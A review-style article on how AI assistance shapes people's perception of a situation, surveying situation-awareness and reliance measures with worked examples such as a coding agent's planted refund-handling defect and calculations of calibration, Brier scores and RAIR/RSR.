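# How AI assistance changes people's perception of a situation, and the effect on reliance and team performance

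## The situation, the AI's picture of it and the person's

People who make decisions with the help of an AI system work from both the facts of the case and the system's output. That output may be a prediction, a recommendation or a finished piece of work, often with an explanation or a confidence score. From these they form a picture of the situation and act on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first looked at how automation changes that picture in cockpits and control rooms. The same question now applies to a doctor who reads a scan alongside a classifier's prediction, and to a programmer who supervises software agents. The *perception gap* is the difference between the situation as a person working with AI perceives it and the situation as it is. It affects how much people rely on the AI, which in turn affects how well the person and the AI perform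 together.

A small billing task shows how someone's picture of a situation can differ from the situation itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code from plain-language instructions. One task was to turn a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member. A refund should lower the total, but the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code that made it skip refunds, as it did cancellations. A member who paid $40 and got $40 back would still show a total of $40 instead of zero. Participants had to pass automatic checks before handing over their work, but the checks included no such case, so the faulty code passed.

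A developer who sees the passing checks and hands over the code has accepted AI output that is wrong. That is *over-reliance*. One participant in the experiment described the reasoning behind it, speaking of the tests and the automatic checks: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. More checking of a general kind would not necessarily have helped either. Rerunning the supplied example could easily miss the defect, and so would a test with a cancelled charge, because the code dealt with cancellations properly. It took a test with a refund in it, or a look at the right lines of code. (Nine of the twelve people who faced this defect did fix it, though participants missed most of the planted defects overall.)

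### Where the person's picture comes from

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers a simple model of how a person arrives at such a picture, with three "spaces". The *observed space* holds the features of the case and everything else the decision-maker has learned about the task. Here, that means the written brief, the sample records, and whatever the developer already knows about refunds. The *prediction space* holds the AI's output, which here is the code. The *perceived space* represents the human decision-maker, who draws on the other two.

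The model is useful mainly because it gives each well-known bias a place. Some biases distort what a person takes from the observed space. Confirmation bias, for example, is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and availability bias is the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. Others distort what a person takes from the prediction space. The main one is *anchoring*, which means adjusting too little away from an answer one has already seen. Rastogi and colleagues also put the weak evidence effect here: feeble support for a conclusion can push people towards the opposite one. (They go on to write these distortions as exponents on the terms of Bayes' rule.)

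*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, extends the model. Rastogi and colleagues had counted explanations as part of the AI's output, but the review gives them a separate *explanation space*, which contains the predictions and whatever accompanies them, such as a confidence level or a rationale. The separation seems worth making because an output and the evidence offered for it can each be wrong without the other. In the billing task, the code was wrong but the report that the checks had passed was true.

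Information can go missing or change at every step of this model, starting with the observed space. Any record of the world leaves things out, and the person and the machine hold different records. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, says that people and AI systems gather information through very different sensors and inputs, and probably interpret it through different *mental models* (lasting ideas of how a system works and where it fails). Ordinary software work has the same problem. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a developer describes having to tell an agent to use the programming language Python, which the developer thought was obvious.

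The AI can then get the prediction wrong even with the right information, as the agent did with the refunds mentioned in the brief. The next loss occurs between the output and the evidence for it. This deserves more suspicion than it usually gets with coding agents, because they often write their own tests. According to *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), controlled experiments have found that tests written by language models often check for what a program does instead of what it should do, so a test can pass because it treats a bug as correct behavior. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by an AI agent, gives the underlying reason, which is that unit tests cover what their author thought of, and the same agent wrote both the tests and the bug.

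*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend the same program in stages. When an agent's own tests ended in a pass, the benchmark's hidden tests still failed in 28.7% of cases if the previous stage had gone right, and in 75.5% if it had gone wrong. So a passing test is weaker evidence when the code already contains an earlier mistake. Tests that people write have limits too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI patches that had passed a benchmark's automated grader. The maintainers rejected roughly half, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the patch did not fix the problem. The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback,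 so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

Finally, information is lost when the person reviews the AI's work. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed (12 of them at one company) had too much code to read, so they took shortcuts. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee. Several also treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, although an agent can depart from its plan. Others skimmed summaries. These are sensible ways to save time, but they mean looking at tests, plans and summaries in place of the code and the agent's actual actions.

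Wang and colleagues, who use the name "perception gap", equate the real world with the observed, prediction and explanation spaces together. That seems too narrow, because a person can take in everything on the screen correctly and still be wrong about the world, and the quality of the decision depends on the world. By their standard, a developer who understood the brief, read the code accurately and noted that the checks had passed would have no gap, even if the brief misstated what the client needed. The wider definition, which uses the facts as the standard, covers this case as well as that of a person who misreads good information.

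### Three sources of the gap

Wang and colleagues trace the gap to three components of mental models, which they take from work by Rania Hodhod and Brian Magerko (2016) on characters in interactive stories.

*False reasoning* means drawing the wrong conclusion from the information at hand, as when the developer concludes that the code is correct because the checks passed. It can also make people trust the AI too little. Wang and colleagues cite algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from algorithms, which can lead people to reject sound reasoning.

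*Mismatched commitments* are wrong ideas about who has taken on which part of the work. A developer may suppose that the checks cover unusual cases when nobody designed them to. The review's example is a word-guessing game in which players judged an AI agent to be more intelligent when it was the "giver". Wang and colleagues suggest that players let the agent's performance in that one role influence their view of its general ability.

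*Inappropriate beliefs* are mistaken views of what the AI, or oneself, can do. They can arise even when the AI improves, because an update that makes it more accurate may also change behaviour its users have learned to expect, and the team can do worse as a result.

The three categories overlap. The word-guessing example could equally count as an inappropriate belief, and Wang and colleagues note that people often conflate commitments with beliefs. The scheme works as a checklist of places to look, but it does not establish three separate causes whose effects could be added up.

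### Situation awareness, and what there is to be aware of

Human-factors research has an older term, *situation awareness*, for how good a person's picture is. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies use, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For the billing code, the first level is noticing that the records contain refunds and that a line of the code handles them. The second is understanding that this line skips refunds when it should subtract them. The third is foreseeing that members will get bills for money the club has already returned.

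A person can reach one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. Five times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a participant ran a test that exposed a defect and had the result on the screen, but did not realise what it meant. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley with 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Because that is a count of favourable studies, it is better evidence that a link exists than of how strong the link is.

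*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies the same three levels to the AI: which cues it picks up, how it represents the task and the person's intent, and which future states it anticipates. In these terms, the billing agent's output reflected that there were refunds but misrepresented what they meant. Most research has measured only the human side, partly because the AI's internal states are hard to observe.

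Awareness also needs an object, and the situation is only one of them. The National Academies list three models that members of a human-AI team have to keep up to date: of the task environment, of the teammate and of oneself. For the developer, these correspond to three different judgements:

- about the situation: is this code right?
- about the AI: how often does this agent get such tasks right, and on which ones does it slip?
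- about oneself: have I checked the part that could be wrong, and would I recognise the error if I saw it?

A person can get one judgement wrong without getting the others wrong. A developer may know that the agent makes mistakes in one in five tasks but not realise that the current task is one of them. Another may misjudge only their own checking, believing it was thorough because they spent ten minutes rerunning an example that could not have failed.

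Two further terms keep such cases apart. *Calibration* is the match between how sure someone is, or how good they think something is, and how often it proves right. For confidence in single answers, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

so that of all the answers in which a person has 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 80 tasks out of 100 right and a developer is 80% sure of every one of them. The developer's calibration is perfect and their discrimination is nil, because their confidence gives no hint as to which 20 need fixing.

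### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the AI will serve one's goal under uncertainty. *Reliance* is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the AI's output. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See set out the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Calibrated trust may often help produce sensible reliance, but a person can have either one without the other.

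People rely on systems without trusting them when they have no good alternative. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about having to go along with the model when working with an unfamiliar software library, because they didn't know enough to check its answers. The researchers call this "trust by necessity", although it is closer to reliance by necessity. In one study cited by Wang and colleagues, assertive wording also made people rely on an AI more without trusting it more, though another study found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. Conversely, a developer may check everything for reasons that have little to do with trust. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees read every line of the agent's code because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of how it worked.

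Knowing about a danger does not reliably change behaviour either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers whose agents ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or of worrying practices did this more often than other developers. The survey data cannot show why, but perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and get more permission requests, which they tire of reviewing. Still, the result counts against the idea that warning people about a system is enough to make them check it.

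*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, distinguished *misuse*, relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, neglecting automation that would help. Research on AI advice now usually applies this distinction to single outputs. In Rastogi and colleagues' notation, $y^*$ is the true answer, $\hat{y}$ is the AI's answer and $\tilde{y}$ is the person's final decision. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong ($\hat{y} \neq y^*$ and $\tilde{y} = \hat{y}$). *Under-reliance* means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right ($\hat{y} = y^*$ and $\tilde{y} \neq \hat{y}$). *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

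The change of scale affects what counts as a mistake. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be acting reasonably if checking takes a lot of effort and errors do little harm. By the newer definition, that person still over-relies in one of every hundred cases.

A person's overall rate of agreement with an AI cannot show that their reliance on it is appropriate. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment with an AI that was right 60% of the time, where the ideal partner would agree with it 60% of the time by accepting all its correct suggestions and rejecting the rest. Someone who accepted 60% of its suggestions at random would have the same rate of agreement. But over 100 yes-or-no decisions they would, on average, accept 24 wrong suggestions and reject 24 correct ones, and so make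 48 wrong decisions.

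## Measuring whether perception matches the facts

To measure a perception gap, a researcher needs to know both what the person believes and what is true, but some popular instruments record only the belief. Those that record both differ in whether the person answers from memory or with the screen in view, whether they answer during the work or after it, and whether they also say how sure they are.

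### Questions with known answers

The best-known instrument is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT), which Endsley devised for flight simulators. It has four steps:

1. Researchers analyse the task to find out what a person doing it must perceive, understand and foresee, and write questions about each.
2. They freeze the simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, and blank all the displays.
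3. The participant answers a set of the questions from memory.
4. The researchers score the answers against the true state of the simulation at that moment.

In the billing task, researchers might blank the developer's editor and ask whether the sample records contain refunds, what the code does with a refund, and what total it will show for a member who paid $40 and got $40 back. Because the code has a defect, the correct answers are "yes", "it skips it" and "$40". A developer who answers "yes", "it subtracts it" and "zero" has perceived the refunds but misunderstood the code, and so mispredicts the bills it will produce.

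The *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays on while an experimenter, or a colleague playing a part in the scenario, asks one question at a time and records both the answer and the response time. The participant can delay a question until they have time for it. The answer may well be on the screen, so the response time matters a lot, because someone who knows the situation, or knows where to look, will answer faster. This is arguably the fairer standard for developers who always have the code open, because they don't need to hold a whole program in memory.

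A developer who is asked about refunds during the task learns that refunds matter. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) raises this objection to real-time questions in general. In the billing task, one such question might expose the defect and so change the perception the researchers wanted to measure. SAGAT carries a similar risk once the task resumes, which is a good reason to ask about many aspects of the situation and not only the one under study.

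### Asking people how aware they were

The *Situation Awareness Rating Technique* (SART) does without a record of the true state. After the task, participants rate ten aspects of it, typically from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, list them in three groups:

- $D$, the demands on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was
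- $S$, the supply of attention: arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity
- $U$, understanding: how much information the person had, how good it was and how familiar the situation was

Each letter stands for the sum of the ratings in its group, and the overall score is

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

The term in brackets is the shortfall of attention, so the score drops when demand exceeds supply. On seven-point ratings, the score can run from −14 to 46. Suppose a developer finds the billing task easy ($D = 7$), feels alert ($S = 21$) and thinks the brief was clear and familiar ($U = 18$). The score is 18 − (7 − 21) = 32, which is high, but none of the ten ratings depends on whether the developer was right, so the refund defect could have been in the code the whole time. The formula simplifies to $U + S - D$, so people can also raise their score just by concentrating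 harder.

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness* (QASA) measures both actual and perceived awareness. Participants read statements about the situation, judge each one true or false, and rate their confidence. For the billing task, one false statement would be "the code subtracts refunds from the total". How well participants separate true statements from false ones gives a score for actual awareness, and their confidence ratings give a score for perceived awareness. A third score measures bias, the tendency to accept statements whether or not they are true. Without it, someone who accepts every statement may look half-informed, because they get all the true ones right.

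In *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity*, Oliveira, Dias and colleagues (2024) used QASA with 22 Portuguese firefighters who had fought a simulated house fire. Across individuals, actual and perceived awareness were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). Thirteen firefighters rated their awareness higher than it was and nine rated it lower, so the errors cancelled out and the average scores were almost the same, at 46.4 for actual awareness and 47.2 for perceived awareness.

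The result is good evidence that averages can hide a mismatch, but much weaker evidence that firefighters have no insight into their own awareness. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 statements, seven true and seven false. If all 22 people had been equally aware, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 12 points in their percentages of correct answers, and the actual figure was 14.6. Most of the differences between individuals could therefore be noise, and noise would not normally correlate with confidence. Counting people as over- or underconfident also assumes that a point on the confidence scale equals a point on the awareness scale.

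### Scoring confidence

If people state their confidence as a percentage, it is in the same units as the share of answers they get right. Researchers can then calculate four scores.

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the share of right answers. *Calibration error* is finer. The researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the distance between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the distances, weighted by group size:

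$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

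where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Discrimination needs a score of its own. A common one is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone whose confidence gives no hint of which answers are right, and 1 for someone who is always surer of the right ones.

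Suppose three people each answer ten true/false probes and get six right. Ana is 90% confident in every answer and Ben is 60% confident in every answer, while Cleo is 90% confident in her six right answers and 50% confident in her four wrong ones.

| | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 (none) |
| Ben | 0 points | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 (none) |
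| Cleo | 14 points | 0.26 | 0.106 | 1 (perfect) |

Ana's six squared errors of 0.01 and four of 0.81 average to a Brier score of 0.33. She would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Ben's six squared errors of 0.16 and four of 0.36 average to 0.24. Like the developer who was 80% sure of every task, Ben has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

For anyone who gives the same confidence $c$ every time and gets a share $p$ right, the Brier score splits into two parts:

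$$(c - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

For Ana this is 0.09 + 0.24, and for Ben 0 + 0.24. Better calibration can remove only the first part. Without getting more answers right, a person can reduce the second part only by being more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Cleo does this, and her Brier score is less than half of Ben's although her calibration is much worse. Her skill is probably more valuable than Ben's for supervising an AI, since she would go back to exactly the four answers that need fixing.

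(Ten probes would be far too few in practice. Calibration error in particular needs plenty of answers at each level of confidence, or luck will look like miscalibration.)

### Scoring estimates of the AI and the team

People also form a view of how accurate the AI is, and of how well they do with its help. The usual way to test these judgements is to ask for a number and subtract the true one:

$$\text{error} = \text{estimated performance} - \text{actual performance}$$

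He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and gave a final answer. After each batch of ten reviews, they estimated how many of the AI's answers and how many of their own final answers were right. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at eight out of ten but had not told the participants.

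On average, participants estimated the AI's score at 5.8, an error of −2.2. They estimated the score for their own AI-assisted answers, which the researchers call team performance, at about 6.5 over the two batches. This was an error of only +0.1, since they actually got about 6.4. Because they underestimated the AI so much, participants thought their final answers were better than its advice by about 0.7 reviews in ten, when they were worse by 1.6.

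The miscalibration scores used by He and colleagues record only the size of each person's error, not its direction. Direction matters because underestimating an AI and overestimating it should have opposite effects on reliance. A signed average keeps the direction, but it can hide errors because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. The signed average for the team was a near-perfect +0.1, but in the first batch people misjudged how well they were doing by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 reviews, depending on how accurate they were. Studies should report both the signed average and the average size of the error.

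Even a perfect total gives no information about individual cases. He and colleagues assessed those by counting the final answers that were both right and given with the top confidence rating. This seems a poor choice because confident wrong answers don't lower the score, so a participant who gave every answer the top rating would get the highest score available to them. The discrimination score above does not have this problem.

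Some researchers ask people whether their trust is well calibrated instead of comparing it with the system's actual performance. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each thought of one AI system they had used and rated three statements about whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could tell when to trust it. Rehman did not record what kind of system each person had in mind or how accurate it was. Suppose two respondents trust their systems completely and strongly agree that this trust is justified, but one system is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Both respondents get the same calibration score, though the second clearly trusts too much.

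Rehman acknowledges that the survey measures whether people believe their trust is well calibrated, not whether it actually is. People who trusted their system more also rated their trust as better calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). That could mean that well-founded trust comes with good judgement about when to trust. But the same result would appear if people who trust a system feel sure that they are right to, even when they aren't. No analysis of the questionnaire could separate these explanations, because it has no data on how well the AI performed.

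### How well the awareness measures work

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews covering 38 instruments, concludes that SAGAT may be the best current practice. Much of the support comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). It defines an instrument's sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which the instrument detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between two levels of expertise or two designs of automation. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% across the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

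These percentages probably overstate the instruments' sensitivity. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that the tally gave a study full credit if at least one of its effects was statistically significant. A SAGAT study can test many questions separately. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. One condition for counting as proper use was analysing the answers by question or by level of awareness, so the rise to 94% may partly reflect extra chances to get a significant result. SAGAT may still be the more sensitive instrument, but how much more is uncertain, and it would help if someone other than its inventor repeated the comparison.

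Some reviews warn that freezing a task can affect performance or alter awareness itself. But in Endsley's count, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or increased workload, while six of 15 found such harm from SPAM, which asks questions while the task continues. One possible reason is that SPAM's questions compete with the task, whereas a freeze stops everything. However, Bakdash and colleagues object that this count treats a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and small studies easily miss real effects. Some tasks can't be frozen at all, such as flying an aircraft, but blanking a programmer's editor for two minutes causes only annoyance.

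Another old objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. Endsley found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which partly answers the objection by suggesting that people don't score well merely because they can hold more in mind. But SAGAT would still count a developer as unaware for forgetting what a function does, even if they could find it in three seconds, whereas SPAM might not. Which measure is better here depends on whether the real task leaves time to look. But SPAM scores correlate with workload, and since people can postpone a question until things calm down, SPAM may measure their awareness at its best.

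There is less evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly answers to different questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low value may be less of a problem for SAGAT than for a personality test. A developer can know exactly how the code handles cancellations but be wrong about refunds, and a good measure of awareness should show that.

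The self-ratings are the least accurate measures. In *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), another of Endsley's meta-analyses, most of the studies found no significant correlation between SART and scores on SAGAT or SPAM, though a few found moderate ones. SART did correlate with workload and confidence. In one study that used both SART and QUASA, a close relative of QASA, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers to the factual questions but got fewer of them right.

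SART ratings can diverge from SAGAT scores mainly because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, people who have missed something often don't know it. Success can also raise the ratings, since people who did well tend to conclude that they must have been aware. The two scores did correlate when Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people guide 20 simulated robots towards a target while marking hazards on a map. Perhaps seeing robots lost to hazards on the display gave people a fair idea of how they were doing. The developers with the refund defect had no such feedback, since all their checks passed. SART is therefore best treated as a measure of how aware people feel, and a study of the perception gap needs both that and a factual score to compare it with.

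### Does awareness predict performance?

The National Academies' statement that situation awareness predicts performance also comes from Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, and Bakdash and colleagues criticize this point in the most detail. Endsley gave a paper the top score for an instrument if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was significant, so a paper with one significant correlation out of ten scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. To estimate the strength of the link, she then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which by Bakdash and colleagues' calculation gave 0.46.

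They went back to 38 of the 46 papers and used all 241 correlations that the papers reported. The average fell to 0.29, and 92% of the correlations were below 0.46. They also showed how easily a paper could earn the top score. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants (the median), a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three tests, also the median, the chance that at least one succeeds is

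$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.79$$

Even 0.29 may be too high, since fourteen of the papers mentioned or implied a total of 139 further results without giving the figures, typically because the results were not statistically significant.

*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis based on a separate systematic search, found an average correlation of 0.24 across 492 effects, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.20 to 0.60. At a correlation of 0.24, differences in awareness account for about 6% of the variation in performance, compared with 21% at a correlation of 0.46. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderately positive. The link therefore looks real but much weaker than Endsley's figures suggest, and it varies so much between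 tasks and measures that a gain in awareness can't be assumed to mean a gain in performance.

Awareness and performance should be only loosely linked. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a study in which pilots of a new fighter aircraft had better awareness but performed below expectations, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics to it. Nguyen and colleagues note that an experienced operator can also perform adequately with poor awareness. A capable AI probably weakens the link further. If a developer does not understand how the billing code works, that will affect the bills only when the agent makes a mistake.

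## Measuring reliance

Better awareness does not guarantee better decisions, so researchers also measure what people do with an AI's output. Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-rated reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

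### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The crudest behavioural measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. People often agree with an AI because they would have reached the same answer alone. Suppose a developer reviews 100 pieces of code, and an AI reviewer labels each one "correct" or "faulty". If the developer's verdict matches the AI's in 73 cases, the AI may have influenced anywhere from none to all of those 73 verdicts.

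Most experiments measure reliance by asking people for each decision twice, before and after they see the AI's advice, as He and colleagues did with the hotel reviews. Psychologists call this the *judge-advisor* design and first used it to study advice between people. Researchers can then calculate the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

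However, asking people for a first answer can change their behaviour. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions don't include one. They reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022). People who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often than people who saw it from the start, and their final answers were less accurate. The two-step design may therefore understate how much people rely on AI in ordinary use. With a coding agent, there is usually no first answer, since the developer uses the agent to avoid writing the code.

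For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a developer expects a job to take 10 hours, the AI predicts 20 and the developer revises the estimate to 13, the weight of advice is 0.3, because the developer moved 3 of the 10 hours towards the AI's prediction. The weight would be 0 if the developer had ignored the prediction and 1 if they had adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. They therefore gave advisers who seemed poor two-thirds as much weight as those who seemed good.

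*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had predicted 11 hours, the same revision to 13 would have given a weight of 3. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way to the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it outright while the rest ignore it. A high weight is only desirable if the advice is better than the first estimate, and the formula doesn't account for whether it is.

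### Counting what the advice changed

Rates of over- and under-reliance depend on whether the AI is right. Traditionally, the over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these rates mix persuasion with coincidence. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone counts as over-relying, although the AI did not talk them into anything. They therefore use only the cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both, and calculate two ratios:

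$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

RAIR stands for *relative AI reliance* and RSR for *relative self-reliance*. Suppose the developer's 100 verdicts break down like this:

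| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer matches AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| wrong | right | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| right | wrong | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **73** | **72** |

The AI is right 75 times and the final verdicts agree with it 73 times, which looks almost ideal, but 28 of the final verdicts are wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 10/25 = 0.40, because the person switched to the AI's correct answer in 10 of the 25 cases where only their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is 12/15 = 0.80, because they kept their correct first answer in 12 of the 15 cases where only the AI was wrong.

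The two methods lead to opposite diagnoses. By the traditional rates, the developer accepted 13 of the AI's 25 wrong answers (52%) and rejected 15 of its 75 right ones (20%), so the main problem seems to be accepting too much. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, the developer abandoned only 3 of 15 right answers after bad advice (20%) but kept 15 of 25 wrong answers despite good advice (60%), so the main problem seems to be ignoring good advice.

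The difference comes from the 60 cases in which the first answer and the advice agreed. Leaving out the 50 in which both were right raises the share of right advice rejected from 20% to 60%, and leaving out the 10 in which both were wrong lowers the share of wrong advice accepted from 52% to 20%. A measure of how many of the AI's errors people accept should include those 10, but there is good reason to leave out all 60 when measuring what the advice changed. An AI that confirms a mistake may also discourage people from rechecking their answer, and neither ratio measures that effect.

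RAIR and RSR are only informative together, because a person can get a perfect RSR by never switching and a perfect RAIR by always switching. When there are only two possible answers, adding the ratios gives a quick test of whether a person does better than switching at random. Someone who switches at random in a share $s$ of disagreements has, on average, a RAIR of $s$ and an RSR of $1 - s$, which add up to 1. The developer's ratios add up to 1.2, so the developer has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

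This test casts doubt on one conclusion from Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the ratios add up to 101.5%. Participants switched after 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, about what random switching would produce, so the high RSR mostly reflects their reluctance to switch.

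For the other participants, the system highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. Their RAIR was 38.9% and their RSR 69.5%, a total of 108.3%, so the highlighting may have helped a little. However, each person judged only 16 reviews, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI, which had 86% accuracy, was wrong on half of them. That left roughly four cases per person for each ratio.

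### How the AI's accuracy distorts the results

Many studies report the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately, by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. This share depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the AI is right in the first place. Take yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows it on a random 70% of cases acts appropriately in

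$$0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

or 60% of them. Someone who follows it on a random 90% does so in

$$0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

or 70%. Neither person can tell good advice from bad. The second scores higher only because they follow a fairly accurate AI more often, and accepting everything would raise the score to 75%.

An intervention that only makes people more compliant can appear to improve their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, with no sign that participants had got better at telling right advice from wrong. A simple check is to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. The difference is zero for people who follow advice at random, however often they follow it.

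Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the range of accuracy that is possible at any given rate of following an AI's advice. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. If they choose at random, it averages 58%.

The same accuracy can also come from different behaviour. The researchers imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. With the first, people go from following the AI's advice 50% of the time to 30%, and all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they go from 50% to 90%, and whenever they override the advice, they are wrong. Reporting only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

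Unlike accepting too much advice, rejecting too much also makes it impossible to outperform the AI, however well a person chooses what to reject. To beat an AI with accuracy $a$, a person has to follow its advice in more than $2a - 1$ of cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that means more than 80% of cases.

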